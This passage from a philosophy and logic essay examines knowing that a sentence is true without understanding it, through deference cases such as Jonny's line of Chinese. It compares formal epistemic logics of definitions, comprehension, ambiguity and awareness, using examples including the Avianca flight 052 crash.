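If Recanati is right, somebody has to understand the word without deferring. If everybody who said "elm" relied on somebody else, the word would not refer to any kind of tree. Bob's case is difficult for this view because the doctrine of the Trinity is by definition a mystery beyond human understanding, and even his teacher and her bishop cannot fully explain it. A Christian might say that God understands it. Unless that is so, Sperber's description fits Bob better than Recanati's, because there may be no definite meaning for Bob to borrow. Sperber's description fits Lisa less well, because her teacher knows exactly what a sun is.

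### When borrowed meaning is enough for knowledge

If people can believe things they do not understand, they can perhaps know them too. This would be a problem for Lai and other critics of the KT-schema, who say that Jonny knows that a sentence is true without knowing what it says. The argument against them goes like this:

1. Someone who defers to other people can believe what a sentence says without understanding it.
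2. A true belief is knowledge if the person got it, with good reason to trust the source, from someone who knew.
3. Ruth believes, on this basis, that some space matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and it is true.
4. So Ruth knows that there is such a space.
5. Jonny accepts the line of Chinese on the same basis, and Chinese speakers settle what it means.
6. So Jonny knows that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland.

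Something has gone wrong by step 6, since Jonny says that the capital is Glasgow. Donnellan, and Moya and Grimaltos, could reject step 1, but then many people would not believe what they sincerely say about diseases, deficits and the stars. Sperber objects that a rule like this would exclude many of the beliefs that anthropologists and historians study. Lai would reject step 2, because he thinks that knowing something requires understanding it as well as having a true belief from a good source. But if knowledge required full understanding, Burge's patient would not know that he has arthritis in his wrists, and he surely does, since doctors have been treating him for it for years.

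Step 5 is the best place to stop the argument, but Recanati's theory makes this harder than it looks. He discusses an example from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, in which a man who speaks no Czech reads a menu and says he will have "kachna", the Czech word for duck, for lunch. Recanati holds that the man's thought is about duck, because he means by the word whatever it means on the menu. If a person can borrow the meaning of a foreign word like this, it is not obvious why he can't do the same with a whole foreign sentence. Jonny would then believe that Edinburgh is the capital, under the description "what this line says".

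The man in the restaurant still understands most of his own thought. He knows that he has ordered something to eat, that he will have to pay for it, and that a waiter who brings him an umbrella has misheard. Sperber makes the same point about Lisa, who can infer from what she says that there are many suns, and so is not just repeating words as she might repeat a Latin formula. Ruth can infer that mathematicians who were trying to prove the conjecture should stop. Jonny can draw inferences about the quiz book, but none about Scotland.

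This suggests that knowledge requires some minimum competence. A person who knows that p should be able to draw at least a few conclusions from p itself and notice when another claim conflicts with it. Jonny fails this test when he answers the question about Glasgow. Ruth passes it in part. She would be puzzled to read that every such space matches the sphere smoothly after all, but not to read that there are no such spaces in three dimensions. She couldn't explain why the second claim is compatible with what she read before.

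Passing a claim on does not require even this much. Suppose Ruth mentions the news to her brother, a topologist. He learns from her that there is an exotic four-dimensional sphere, and understands this far better than she does. She need not have known this herself to tell him. Jonny could send the line of Chinese to a friend in Beijing with a note saying that it is true, and the friend would learn that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland. The person who passes a sentence on may only need to know that it is true, but the hearer has to understand it. Longworth (2010), in *Some Models of Linguistic Understanding*, accordingly judges theories of understanding partly by whether they explain how hearers gain knowledge from what they are told.

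The minimum competence is harder to identify. Putnam thought that the competence people expect of a speaker depends on the culture and the topic. English speakers have to be able to tell tigers from leopards, but they need not be able to tell elms from beeches, and hardly anyone has to recognise the metal molybdenum. Recanati infers that someone who relies entirely on others for "elm" still understands the word, whereas someone who does this for "tiger" does not. Knowing that a claim is true seems to require less than understanding its words. If a zookeeper tells a man that a tiger has escaped, the man knows that a tiger has escaped even if all he knows about tigers is that they are large cats.

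Understanding usually develops gradually. Recanati first proposed that a learner thinks with an unfamiliar word as if it were in quotation marks. Woodfield objected that this doesn't fit the gradual way people master words, because the learner would have to drop the quotation marks at some moment. Recanati accepted the objection and now suggests that a new word works as a concept of its own from the start, and slowly merges with what the learner finds out about the thing it refers to. He admits that he does not know how the merging happens.

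People also apply stricter or looser standards depending on why they are asking. In *Reply to Frapolli* (2004), Recanati distinguishes people who knowingly borrow a word, like the pupil with his synecdoches, from those who don't notice that they have only partly mastered one, like many people who talk about arthritis. He says the second group know what they are saying by everyday standards, even if almost nobody does by the strictest ones. Something similar seems true of Ruth. A friend who had missed the news could fairly say that Ruth knew there was an exotic four-dimensional sphere, while an examiner in topology could fairly deny it.

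Even the loosest everyday standard excludes Jonny, who would get the question about the capital wrong. If Chen told him that the sentence named the capital of Scotland, he would still answer "Glasgow" until Chen told him which city it named. No single remark could make the same difference for Ruth, because Chen can translate the line into thoughts that Jonny already has, whereas Ruth would first have to learn some topology.

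## A logic in which agents know truths but not definitions

Jonny lacks only a translation, so his case is simple enough to model in a formal logic. The obvious candidate is epistemic logic, whose modern form comes largely from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates epistemic logic with Zoe, who is wondering what is in her yard. There could be a hen, a dog, both or neither, which makes four possible worlds. In fact there is only a hen. Zoe can't see the yard, but she can hear the hen, which never stops clucking. The dog never barks. So she can rule out the two worlds with no hen, but not the world with both animals. She knows there is a hen because there is one in every world she can't rule out. She doesn't know whether there is a dog, because one remaining world has a dog and the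 other doesn't. Logicians write K*p* for "the agent knows that *p*", and count it as true exactly when *p* is true in every world the agent can't rule out.

The letter *p* stands for a whole sentence, and the model represents that sentence only by the worlds in which it is true. So knowing *p* is the same as knowing that *p* is true, and the KT-schema holds.

A logician could try to represent Jonny's situation with two letters, *p* for the line of Chinese and *q* for "Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland". In some models he knows *p* but not *q*. But this doesn't distinguish him from Zoe, who knows that there is a hen but not that there is no dog, and those two sentences are unrelated. To describe Jonny, the logician also has to state that *p* means *q*. The closest available formula is *p* ↔ *q*, which is true whenever *p* and *q* are both true or both false, so it holds for any two true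 sentences. If the logician makes *p* ↔ *q* true in every world, Jonny knows *q* whenever he knows *p*, and the model no longer describes him.

Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, remarks that epistemic logicians have paid little attention to understanding, although some of their medieval predecessors seem to have thought it more basic than knowing. Wei's logic is about understanding why something is so, with levels for the different standards a child and an astrophysicist must meet in explaining why the Earth orbits the Sun. Gattinger and Wang instead built a logic for understanding what a sentence means.

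### A definition in every world

The logic builds on public announcement logic, which adds a way to describe what people learn when somebody truthfully tells everyone something. An announcement removes every world in which the announced statement was false. As *Muddy Waters* (2025) explains, *p* can be true without Ann knowing it, but if somebody announces a simple fact *p*, Ann knows it afterwards. Some statements stop being true when people announce them. For example, "It is raining and Ann doesn't know it" may be true until somebody tells Ann.

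Gattinger and Wang add to this a definition function, which gives every letter a definition in every world. A definition is a formula made of letters, "not" (¬) and "and" (∧). They treat "*p* or *q*" (*p* ∨ *q*) as short for ¬(¬*p* ∧ ¬*q*). A letter defined as itself is basic.

Replacing each letter in a formula with its definition gives the formula's full meaning. Suppose *p* means "*r* or *s*" and *q* means "not *o*", where *r*, *s* and *o* are basic. Then "*p* and not *o*" and "(*r* or *s*) and *q*" both become "(*r* or *s*) and not *o*", so they have the same meaning. Gattinger and Wang write P ≡ Q for sameness of meaning. P ≡ Q is true in a world if replacing the letters with their definitions in that world turns P and Q into the same formula, symbol for symbol.

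These models must satisfy two conditions. The first is that formulas with the same full meaning must have the same truth value. This has to cover all formulas, not just single letters. If *p* means "*q* and *r*", for example, it should be impossible for *p* to be true while *q* is false, and a rule that compared only single letters wouldn't guarantee that.

The second condition is that any letter appearing in another letter's definition must be basic. This prevents circles, such as *p* meaning *r* while *r* means "*p* and *q*". It also prevents chains of definitions. If *r* means *s*, then *p* cannot be defined as *r* and must be defined directly as *s*.

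Sentences with the same meaning always have the same truth value, but the reverse doesn't hold. *Decidability of Intuitionistic Sentential Logic with Identity via Sequent Calculus (2022)* recounts that Roman Suszko had already separated the two by adding a connective to ordinary logic which states that two sentences describe the same situation. His axioms require that every sentence be identical with itself, that identical sentences have the same truth value, and that replacing part of a sentence with something identical produce an identical sentence. They allow *p* to be identical with "*p* and *p*", which Gattinger and Wang rule out.

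### Jonny in three worlds

Definitions can differ from world to world, so an agent can be unsure what a sentence means, just as Zoe is unsure about the dog. Gattinger and Wang give an example with three worlds. It fits Jonny if *p* is the line of Chinese, *q* is "Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland" and *r* is "Paris is the capital of France". Both *q* and *r* are basic.

| World | Definition of *p* | *p* | *q* | *r* |
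|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | *q* (Edinburgh) | true | true | true |
| Second world | *r* (Paris) | true | true | true |
| Third world | *r* (Paris) | true | false | true |

Jonny can't rule out any of the three worlds. The line is true in all of them, so he knows *p*, as he should after Chen's assurance. He doesn't know *q*, because Edinburgh isn't the capital in the third. *p* ≡ *q* is true in the actual world, but he doesn't know this either, because the line is about Paris in the other two worlds.

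Now suppose Chen announces that *p* ↔ *q*, meaning that the line and "Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland" are both true or both false. This removes the third world, so Jonny knows *q* and can answer the question about Glasgow. But the line still means different things in the actual world and the second, so for all he knows it is about Paris. He learns what it means only if Chen announces that *p* ≡ *q*, which removes the second world too.

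Definitions also help with Γ, the name for whichever of Goldbach's conjecture and its denial is true. Stalnaker's model implies that everyone who has heard of the conjecture knows whether it is true, and definitions avoid this result. Let *g* be the conjecture, treated as a basic sentence. In one world *g* is true and Γ means *g*, and in another *g* is false and Γ means "not *g*". Γ is true in both, so the reader knows that Γ is true without knowing whether *g* is true. But one of these worlds must be mathematically impossible, and the logic doesn't explain why somebody who fully understands "even" and "prime" can't rule it out.

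The converse case, understanding without knowing, needs only two worlds. In each world *p* means *q*, but the two are both true in one world and both false in the other. The agent knows that *p* means *q*, and therefore that they have the same truth value, but doesn't know whether *p* is true. Jonny would have been in this position if Chen had translated the line but refused to say whether the line was correct.

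Two people can also understand different parts of a sentence. Suppose Ann and Ben both know that a sentence in a letter means "Bruno is teetotal and illiterate". Ann knows that "illiterate" means unable to read, and Ben knows that "teetotal" means never drinking alcohol. If they tell each other, they both learn that the sentence means that Bruno doesn't drink and can't read.

An agent can also learn meanings by matching patterns. If somebody asserts "(*p* and *p′*) or *p″*" and later explains that this means "*q* or (*r* and *r′*)", a listener who recognizes the structure of both formulas can work out that *q* means "*p* and *p′*" and that *p″* means "*r* and *r′*". This works only for "and", "or" and "not", because the logic doesn't divide sentences any further, so when Chen translates the line of Chinese, Jonny can't work out in this way which characters stand for Edinburgh.

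Gattinger and Wang hope to extend their approach to encrypted messages, where partial understanding is common. A person with one key may be able to open a message and read its first part but not its second, which needs a key she doesn't have. She may not even realise that the second part is another encrypted message.

An announcement in this logic removes worlds but never changes the definitions in the remaining worlds. It can therefore represent someone learning what "Neptune" names, but not Leverrier giving the planet its name.

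### The monk and the jelly maker

The Japanese comic story *Konnyaku Mondo* ("jelly dialogue") shows how people can agree on a sentence and mean different things by it. Rokubei, a jelly maker, moves into the empty temple next door and pretends to be a monk. A travelling Zen monk challenges him to a debate. Rokubei knows nothing about Buddhism, so he keeps silent at first, then starts answering the monk's movements with gestures. The monk takes this to be a style of debating, and eventually declares that Rokubei's thoughts are far more profound than his, apologises and leaves. But Rokubei thought the monk was insulting his jelly, and his own gestures were angry replies.

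Rokubei and the monk both accept the sentence "Rokubei has defeated the monk". In Gattinger and Wang's model, *r* can be read as the claim that Rokubei won an argument about Buddhism, and *q* as the claim that he silenced a man who insulted his jelly. The monk is sure that the sentence means *r*, that *r* is true and that *q* is false. Rokubei is sure that it means *q*, that *q* is true and that *r* is false.

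The two men can't both be right, so the model has to represent belief, not knowledge. Zoe can't rule out the actual world, because nobody has evidence against what is true, but each man has mistakenly ruled it out. Gattinger and Wang allow for such mistakes by not assuming that whatever an agent is sure of is true, and they write □ instead of K to avoid suggesting knowledge. Logicians who want to model knowledge can add that assumption.

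Gattinger and Wang doubt that "Rokubei has defeated the monk" has any single real meaning. But their definition function must assign it one in the actual world, where they also make the sentence true. In the story, Rokubei didn't win an argument about Buddhism, and the monk wasn't being rude about jelly. So in the actual world the sentence must either mean something else or be basic, and the story gives no hint of what it would then mean.

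Agreement of this kind isn't always a mistake. Gattinger and Wang mention two brothers who disagree about which of them officially represents their father. The brothers avoid a quarrel for now by agreeing that he has exactly one successor.

### Knowing the definition

An agent can know that *p* and *q* have the same meaning, written K(*p* ≡ *q*), without understanding *p*. Jonny could learn from Chen that a line of Chinese and a line of Finnish mean the same thing without being able to read either. Gattinger and Wang therefore define an operator, Kd, for knowing a definition. Kd(*p*) is true if, in every world the agent can't rule out, *p* has the same full definition as in the actual world. In the three-world example Kd(*p*) is false, because the definition is *q* in one world and *r* in the others. In Jonny's case, both lines may mean *q* in one world and *r* in another, so he knows that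 they match without knowing the definition of either. If he understood one line and knew that the other meant the same, he would understand both.

The operator resembles one for knowing the value of something, such as a password. Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, explains how Hintikka analysed such knowledge. I know that you have a password if, in every world I can't rule out, you have one. I know *what* it is only if there is one particular string that is your password in all those worlds. Logics that express this with "there is some" tend to be hard to work with, and for many of them no computer program could decide which formulas are valid. Wang proposes treating "knows what" as a single operator instead, and Kd is built on the same plan. (Naumov and Ros's operator for comprehension, in *Comprehension and Knowledge* (2020), works differently.)

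Hintikka also held that someone can get a correct answer to "Who gave the first speech?" and still not know who gave it. For example, "the first speaker" is correct but may be useless. The label "what that line of Chinese says" is useless in the same way. Jonny knows that *p* means whatever *p* means, but this doesn't make Kd(*p*) true, because the label picks out different things in different worlds.

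Gattinger and Wang say that an agent explicitly knows *p*, written Kx(*p*), if the agent knows that *p* is true and knows its definition. This is close to Lai's account of knowledge as truth plus content, except that the two parts are connected, because Kd concerns the definition of the same sentence the agent knows to be true. In the three-world example, Jonny understands *q* and knows that *p* is true, but he doesn't explicitly know *p* until Chen announces that *p* ≡ *q*. After that, he explicitly knows *q* too.

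Definitions in this logic can contain only letters, "and" and "not", which limits what an agent can explicitly know. A Chinese sentence meaning "Chen knows that Edinburgh is the capital" couldn't be given that definition, because it would contain K. The tasks Gattinger and Wang leave for later include extending the logic to such sentences and finding axioms for Kd.

### Soundness, completeness and a failure of compactness

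Gattinger and Wang do give axioms for the main logic, without Kd. Some make ≡ behave like identity, so every formula means the same as itself and a letter can be replaced with something that means the same. Others concern the structure of formulas. "Not P" means the same as "not Q" exactly when P means the same as Q. Two conjunctions mean the same exactly when their first parts mean the same and their second parts do too. No negation means the same as a conjunction, and no letter means the same as a longer formula that contains it.

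They prove that these axioms are sound and weakly complete, meaning that a formula has a proof if and only if it is true in every world of every model. The completeness proof begins by repeatedly rewriting each formula with announcements until it becomes an equivalent formula without them. For instance, "after an announcement of *p*, *q* is true" becomes "if *p*, then *q*".

The harder step is to construct a model for any consistent formula that remains. Each world in this model is a complete and consistent description of how things could be, and each description must give every letter one definition. The natural choice is the longest formula that means the same as the letter according to the description. Gattinger and Wang show that there can be only finitely many such formulas, which ensures that there is a longest one.

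Suppose some letter had infinitely many definitions. A single formula contains only finitely many letters, so the definitions would have to keep getting longer. Any two of them can combine into a more detailed one. For example, "*p* and (*q* and *r*)" and "not *s*, and *t*" combine into "not *s*, and (*q* and *r*)". If we combine the definitions one after another, longer formulas keep replacing letters, and these replacements form a tree. Each formula has only finitely many places for a replacement, so a tree with infinitely many replacements must have a branch that never ends. But there are only finitely many letters, so one must reappear inside its own expansion on that branch. This makes its definition circular, which the axioms forbid.

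Two definitions can be circular together even if neither is circular alone. For example, "*p* means *q* and *r*" and "*q* means *p* and *r*" together imply that *p* means "(*p* and *r*) and *r*".

The proof requires a finite stock of letters, and completeness fails for infinite lists of formulas. Suppose that *p*₁ means "*p*₂ and *p*₃", *p*₂ means "*p*₃ and *p*₄", and so on without end. Any finite part of the list has a model, in which the last letters are basic, but the whole list has none because no letter is basic. Yet nobody can derive a contradiction from the whole list, since a proof can use only finitely many of its formulas. Logicians call such a logic non-compact.

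### How much sameness of meaning requires

In this logic, some sentences that most people would say have the same meaning have different meanings. "Ann is not both rich and happy" and "Ann is either not rich or not happy" are true in exactly the same circumstances. If *p* is "Ann is rich" and *q* is "Ann is happy", the first is ¬(*p* ∧ *q*) and the second is ¬*p* ∨ ¬*q*, which written out in full is ¬(¬¬*p* ∧ ¬¬*q*). For the two to have the same meaning, *p* would have to mean the same as ¬¬*p*, but the logic's ban on circularity prevents a letter from meaning the same as a longer formula that contains it. Gattinger and Wang instead attribute the result to the axiom that no negation means the same as a conjunction, but that axiom doesn't distinguish the two formulas, because both are negations.

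Similarly, "It's windy and rainy" doesn't have the same meaning as "It's rainy and windy", and moving a pair of brackets changes the meaning of a formula. If a line of Chinese means the first and Chen translates it as the second, his translation counts as wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) uses the same pair of sentences to argue against dividing propositions as finely as the sentences that express them, since no two sentences could then express the same proposition.

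Fine divisions are also useful for modeling real people, who miss simple inferences. Someone might believe "A and B" without ever concluding that B, so a theory of such people needs to treat very similar sentences as different. But the divisions don't make the agents in Gattinger and Wang's logic more realistic reasoners, because those agents still know everything that follows from what they know. Jonny knows that the line of Chinese is either true or not true, which is reasonable, but he also knows every logical truth, however long, that anyone could construct from the line. Gattinger and Wang say that users may see the divisions as a problem or as a feature, depending on the application.

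### Who understands the basic sentences

If a sentence is basic in every world that an agent can't rule out, its definition is the same in all of them, and the agent counts as understanding it. In the three-world example, Jonny therefore understands "Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland". This is correct, but only because the example began by making that sentence basic in all three worlds. The same model would also count someone who had never heard of Edinburgh as understanding the sentence.

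Adding worlds where the sentence has some other definition would make such a person unsure of its meaning, but another problem would remain. Anyone who knows the definition of a sentence must also understand every basic sentence in that definition, because the second condition on models makes those sentences basic in all the same worlds. Suppose Jonny reads only English and a Chinese woman reads only Chinese. If the English sentence is the definition of the Chinese one, she can't understand the Chinese sentence without understanding the English one. If the Chinese sentence is the definition of the English one, Jonny can't understand the English sentence without understanding the Chinese one.

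Both of them are right only if the two sentences share a definition made from other basic sentences, which both people understand. Since the two people have no language in common, these basic sentences can't be in English or Chinese. They would have to belong to something like a shared language of thought, and the question of what understanding consists in arises again for that language. Gattinger and Wang don't claim to answer it. In Dummett's terms, their theory is modest, since it matches new sentences with meanings the agents already have.

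This makes the logic a poor model of Ruth, who has heard that an exotic four-dimensional sphere exists. Gattinger and Wang consider adding a way to announce a sentence's definition. With this addition, hearers always understand a sentence after a true announcement of its definition, because only worlds with that definition remain. If someone read Ruth the definition of an exotic sphere, then in the logic she would understand the news as well as a topologist does.

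*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo 2026) avoids this by dropping definitions. It gives each basic sentence a topic, and each agent a range of topics the agent can grasp. Its example, adapted from Stalnaker, is William III of England, who could know that England could avoid a war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. A sentence's content is its topic together with the set of worlds where it is true, so the two sentences about Ann being rich and happy have the same content. In this logic, Ruth's trouble is easy to describe. Four-dimensional topology is outside her range.

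But on their account, an agent who can't grasp the topic of a sentence is automatically ignorant of whether it is true. Ruth would then be ignorant of whether the conjecture is false, even though she has read that mathematicians disproved it. If Jonny can't grasp the topic of the line of Chinese, he too is ignorant of whether it is true, and he has learned nothing from Chen's assurance.

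## Logics of comprehension, ambiguity and awareness

Gattinger and Wang model a sentence that someone doesn't understand by giving it different definitions in different worlds. Naumov and Ros treat it as ambiguous, and their logic has one operator for knowing a sentence and another for comprehending it. Their main example is an air crash.

On 25 January 1990, an air traffic controller in New York told the crew of Avianca flight 052 from Bogotá that he would take them about fifteen miles north-east and then turn them back towards the runway. He asked if that was fine "with you and your fuel". The first officer replied, "I guess so thank you very much". About eight minutes later the plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 73 of the 158 people on board.

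Naumov and Ros explain the misunderstanding by how people in different cultures speak to those in authority. In cultures where people speak fairly freely, "I guess so" means that there is enough fuel, perhaps with some annoyance at the detour. In more deferential cultures, such as Colombia's, it can be a respectful way of warning that there isn't. In the United States it could mean either. Controllers told investigators that they would have acted at once on "Mayday", "Pan, pan, pan" or "Emergency", but the pilots said "emergency" only to each other.

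### States and meanings

In this logic, as in Zoe's case, there are several states of the world that an agent can't rule out. Each state also has a set of meanings, and a sentence is true or false in a state *under a meaning*. The two operators are then:

- K*p*: the agent knows *p* if *p* is true under every meaning in every state she can't rule out.
- C*p*: the agent comprehends *p* if, within each state she can't rule out, *p* has the same truth value under every meaning. It may still be true in one state and false in another.

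Let *p* be "I guess so", which counts as true when the words accurately describe the plane's situation.

| State | Bogotá: *p* as a warning | New York: *p* as reassurance | New York: *p* as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough fuel | false | true | false |
| Not enough fuel | true | false | true |

Before the officer answers, the controllers can't tell which of the two states is actual. If the plane had been landing in Bogotá, they would have shared the crew's culture, and *p* would have had only one meaning. They wouldn't have known *p*, but they would have comprehended it, because there would have been no second meaning under which its truth value could differ. In New York, *p* is true under one meaning and false under the other in both states, so the controllers neither know it nor comprehend it.

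Once the officer had spoken, controllers in Bogotá who trusted him could rule out the state with enough fuel, but those in New York who trusted him could rule out neither state, because in each one his words are true under at least one possible meaning.

In another example, a robotic guard called Ava looks after a building with doors X, Y and Z. She is told that all visitors must enter "through door X or through door Y and wear a badge". This may mean that visitors must wear a badge whichever of the two doors they use, which is (*x* ∨ *y*) ∧ *b*. Or it may mean that they need a badge only if they use door Y, which is *x* ∨ (*y* ∧ *b*).

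Naumov and Ros assume that there will be one visitor. If X is open, there are six possible states, since the visitor may use any of three doors, with or without a badge. The two meanings disagree only in the state where he comes through X without a badge. If X is closed, he can't use it, so four states remain, and the meanings agree in all of them. Ava always knows whether X is open, so she comprehends the instruction only on days when X is closed.

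Naumov and Ros take this to show that extra knowledge improves Ava's comprehension. But it seems more natural to say that when X is closed, she can do her job without settling what the instruction means. If a visitor phoned to ask whether he would need a badge to use door X next week, she still could not answer him, just as she could not when the door was open.

### The axioms

The logic has ten axioms. Three are standard for knowledge. Whatever an agent knows is true, if she doesn't know something then she knows that she doesn't, and she knows whatever follows from two things she knows, one of which says that the other implies it. The remaining seven involve comprehension:

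1. K*p* → C*p*: an agent comprehends whatever she knows.
2. C*p* → KC*p*: if she comprehends a sentence, she knows that she does.
3. C*p* → C¬*p*: if she comprehends a sentence, she comprehends its denial.
4. C*p* → (C*q* → C(*p* → *q*)): if she comprehends two sentences, she comprehends "if *p*, then *q*".
5. K(*p* ↔ *q*) → (C*p* → C*q*): if she knows that two sentences have the same truth value and comprehends one, she comprehends the other.
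6. CₐC_b*p*: everyone comprehends the claim that a certain person comprehends *p*, even if they don't comprehend *p*.
7. Cₐ(C_b*p* → *p*): everyone comprehends the claim "if that person comprehends *p*, then *p*".

Naumov and Ros call the last axiom "Incomprehensible" because they have no clear intuition of why it is true, but its proof is short. Whether Chen comprehends a sentence depends only on the state. If he doesn't, "if Chen comprehends it, it is true" holds under every meaning, since logicians count a conditional as true when its "if" part is false. If he does, the sentence has the same truth value under every meaning, and so does the conditional.

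Naumov and Ros prove that a formula follows from these axioms exactly when it is true in every state and under every meaning of every model. They leave open whether a program could always decide if a given formula follows.

Some of the axioms require agents to recognise their own ignorance better than people do. For example, Jonny doesn't know that Glasgow is the capital, but he thinks he does, so he doesn't know that he doesn't know it. The axioms also imply that anyone who doesn't comprehend a sentence knows that she doesn't. This fits the line of Chinese, which Jonny knows he can't read, but it fits the crash badly, because a controller who knew that he didn't understand an answer about fuel would presumably have asked again.

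### Why the logic needs both operators

Naumov and Ros prove that no formula containing only K expresses the same thing as C*p*. They compare two models, each with one agent, two states that she can't tell apart, and two meanings. The table shows when *p* is true.

| State | Model A, meaning 1 | Model A, meaning 2 | Model B, meaning 1 | Model B, meaning 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | false |
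| 2 | false | false | true | false |

In model A, the truth of *p* depends only on the state, so the agent comprehends *p* but doesn't know whether it is true. In model B, its truth depends only on the meaning, so she doesn't comprehend *p*.

Swapping states and meanings turns one model into the other. State 2 under meaning 1 in A, for example, corresponds to state 1 under meaning 2 in B. The swap doesn't affect "not" or "if", and it doesn't affect whether the agent knows something, because knowing requires truth in all four combinations of state and meaning. State 1 under meaning 1 corresponds to itself, so any formula built from *p* with K, "not" and "if" has the same truth value there in both models. But C*p* is true there in A and false in B, so without C the logic couldn't distinguish someone who doesn't know the facts from someone who doesn't know what the words mean.

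For the converse, Naumov and Ros use two models in which every state has just one meaning. One has a single state, where *p* is true, so the agent knows *p*. The other adds a state where *p* is false, which she can't rule out, so she doesn't know *p*. Because everybody comprehends everything when there is only one meaning, no formula without K can distinguish the state where *p* is true in one model from the state where it is true in the other.

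### Knowing without comprehending

The first comprehension axiom, K*p* → C*p*, holds because a sentence that is true under every meaning has the same truth value under every meaning. This logic therefore rules out Jonny's case, in which he knows that the line of Chinese is true but doesn't understand it.

Suppose that, as far as Jonny can tell, the line means either that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland or that Paris is the capital of France. He knows that Paris is the capital of France, but he can't rule out a state in which the Scottish capital is Glasgow. Before he asks Chen, he doesn't comprehend the line, because in the Glasgow state it is false under the first meaning and true under the second.

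When Chen assures Jonny that the line is true, Jonny can discard the Edinburgh meaning from the Glasgow state. The line is then true under every remaining meaning, so he knows it and therefore counts as comprehending it. He still doesn't know which city it is about, or that Edinburgh is the capital. The axiom would be reasonable if K*p* meant knowing what the line says, because Lai also thinks that such knowledge requires understanding. But Jonny satisfies the definition of K*p* without learning anything about Scotland.

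This logic also attributes comprehension too easily when all the candidate meanings are true. Suppose Chen tells Jonny that a second line says either that Paris is the capital of France or that Rome is the capital of Italy, but won't say which. Jonny knows both facts, so in this logic he comprehends the line. He would also comprehend a line that said either that Paris is the capital of Italy or that Rome is the capital of France, because he knows both are false.

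Jonny doesn't even need to know whether a line is true to count as comprehending it. Suppose Chen tells him that a third line is true if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is. Jonny comprehends the conjecture, so by the fifth comprehension axiom he also comprehends the line, even though Chen has not told him what it says. Gattinger and Wang avoid this result by distinguishing sameness of truth value from sameness of meaning.

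One could repair the definition by requiring the meanings to agree in every state, including those the agent has ruled out. Jonny would then not comprehend the line about Paris or Rome, because the two meanings differ in states where only one of those cities is a capital. Ava would never comprehend her instruction, whether or not door X was open, which seems right. But the definition would no longer give Naumov and Ros's main result about Ava, that knowing about the door helps her to comprehend.

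### The clause that Naumov and Ros reject

Naumov and Ros also considered a definition on which an agent knows a sentence *under a particular meaning* if the sentence, with that meaning, is true in every state she can't rule out. They rejected this because an agent could then know that a sentence was true under one meaning and false under another. If somebody else had written the sentence, she wouldn't know whether it was true.

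The line could mean that Paris is the capital of France, which Jonny knows, or that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland, which he doesn't. It actually means the second, so the rejected definition correctly implies that he doesn't know what the line says. The adopted definition describes something closer to knowing that a sentence is true.

A logic could use both definitions if it marked each sentence's actual meaning and let agents rule out combinations of a state and a meaning, not only whole states. After Chen's assurance, Jonny would be left with three combinations, Edinburgh as the capital with either meaning and Glasgow as the capital with the Paris meaning. The line is true in all three, so he knows that it is true. But he doesn't know it under its actual meaning, which would make it false if the capital were Glasgow. The first kind of knowledge corresponds to the diagonal of Stalnaker's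 matrix and the second to a row.

### Who the ambiguity belongs to

Another difficulty is that this logic assigns meanings to states, not to people. In the New York model, the first officer doesn't comprehend his own answer, even though he knows how much fuel there is. The answer's two meanings disagree in the actual state, so nobody can comprehend it.

Naumov and Ros say that the ambiguity would disappear if the controller knew about the crew's culture. It is hard to represent him learning this. If the description of each state included the crew's culture, he could learn about it by ruling out some states. But the officer's words would then have only one meaning in each state, so the controller would count as comprehending the officer before learning anything about the crew.

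*A logic for reasoning about ambiguity* (Halpern and Kets, 2014) gives each agent their own interpretation in order to explain a puzzle in economics. The game theorist Robert Aumann had proved that people who start with the same probabilities can't have different ones later if everybody knows about the difference, everybody knows that everybody knows, and so on. But buyers and sellers of a stock seem to disagree openly about its value. Halpern and Kets suggest that people may share their starting probabilities and still disagree because they interpret the same information differently.

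They let B*p* mean that an agent is certain of *p*, that is, gives it a probability of 1. If the controller is thinking about what the first officer believes, there are two ways to interpret "The officer believes *p*":

- If it doesn't occur to the controller that the officer might interpret *p* differently, the sentence is true when *p*, *as the controller interprets it*, holds in every state that the officer thinks possible.
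- If he realises that the officer may interpret it differently, the sentence is true when *p*, *as the officer interprets it*, holds in every state that the officer thinks possible.

Suppose the officer means "I guess so" as a warning and the controller hears it as reassurance. On the first approach, the controller takes the officer's belief in *p* to be a belief that there is enough fuel, and lets the plane fly on. On the second, if he also knows how the officer uses the words, he concludes that the fuel is low.

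Halpern and Kets prove that, in their models, letting agents interpret sentences differently does not change which formulas are always true. For agents who realise that others may interpret sentences differently, the proof makes a copy of every state for each agent, interprets sentences in those copies as that agent does, and lets each agent consider only their own copies possible. Differences between interpretations then become ordinary differences between states. The result no longer holds for such agents if they must all start with the same probabilities, which is the case that interests economists.

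Another method replaces *p* with separate sentences for "*p* as the officer interprets it" and "*p* as the controller interprets it". This works well for part of Jonny's case, since he can be certain that the line, as Chen interprets it, is true without being certain that Edinburgh is the capital. But this logic also requires Jonny to have an interpretation of the line, and he has none. It is better suited to the monk and the jelly maker, who each had a clear idea of what had happened.

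### Awareness

Agents in the logics discussed so far, such as Gattinger and Wang's, know everything that follows from what they know. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) proposes several ways to avoid it, one of which requires an agent to be aware of a concept before having beliefs about it.

Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, describe the usual form of such a logic. Each agent has a list of the sentences she is aware of. She implicitly knows *p*, written I*p*, if *p* is true in every world she can't rule out, as in ordinary epistemic logic. She explicitly knows it, written E*p*, if she is aware of it as well:

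E*p* ↔ (I*p* ∧ A*p*)

If the line of Chinese isn't on Jonny's list, he implicitly knows it without explicitly knowing it. This resembles Gattinger and Wang's description of him, with awareness in place of knowing a definition. But implicit knowledge is supposed to be what someone *could* come to know from what she already knows, given enough concepts and reasoning power. Jonny needs no more reasoning to know that the line is true, and he'll say so if asked. The list also doesn't record what sentences mean. When Chen translates the line for him, a logician can add the line to his list, but the list would be the same whether the translation was about Edinburgh or Paris.

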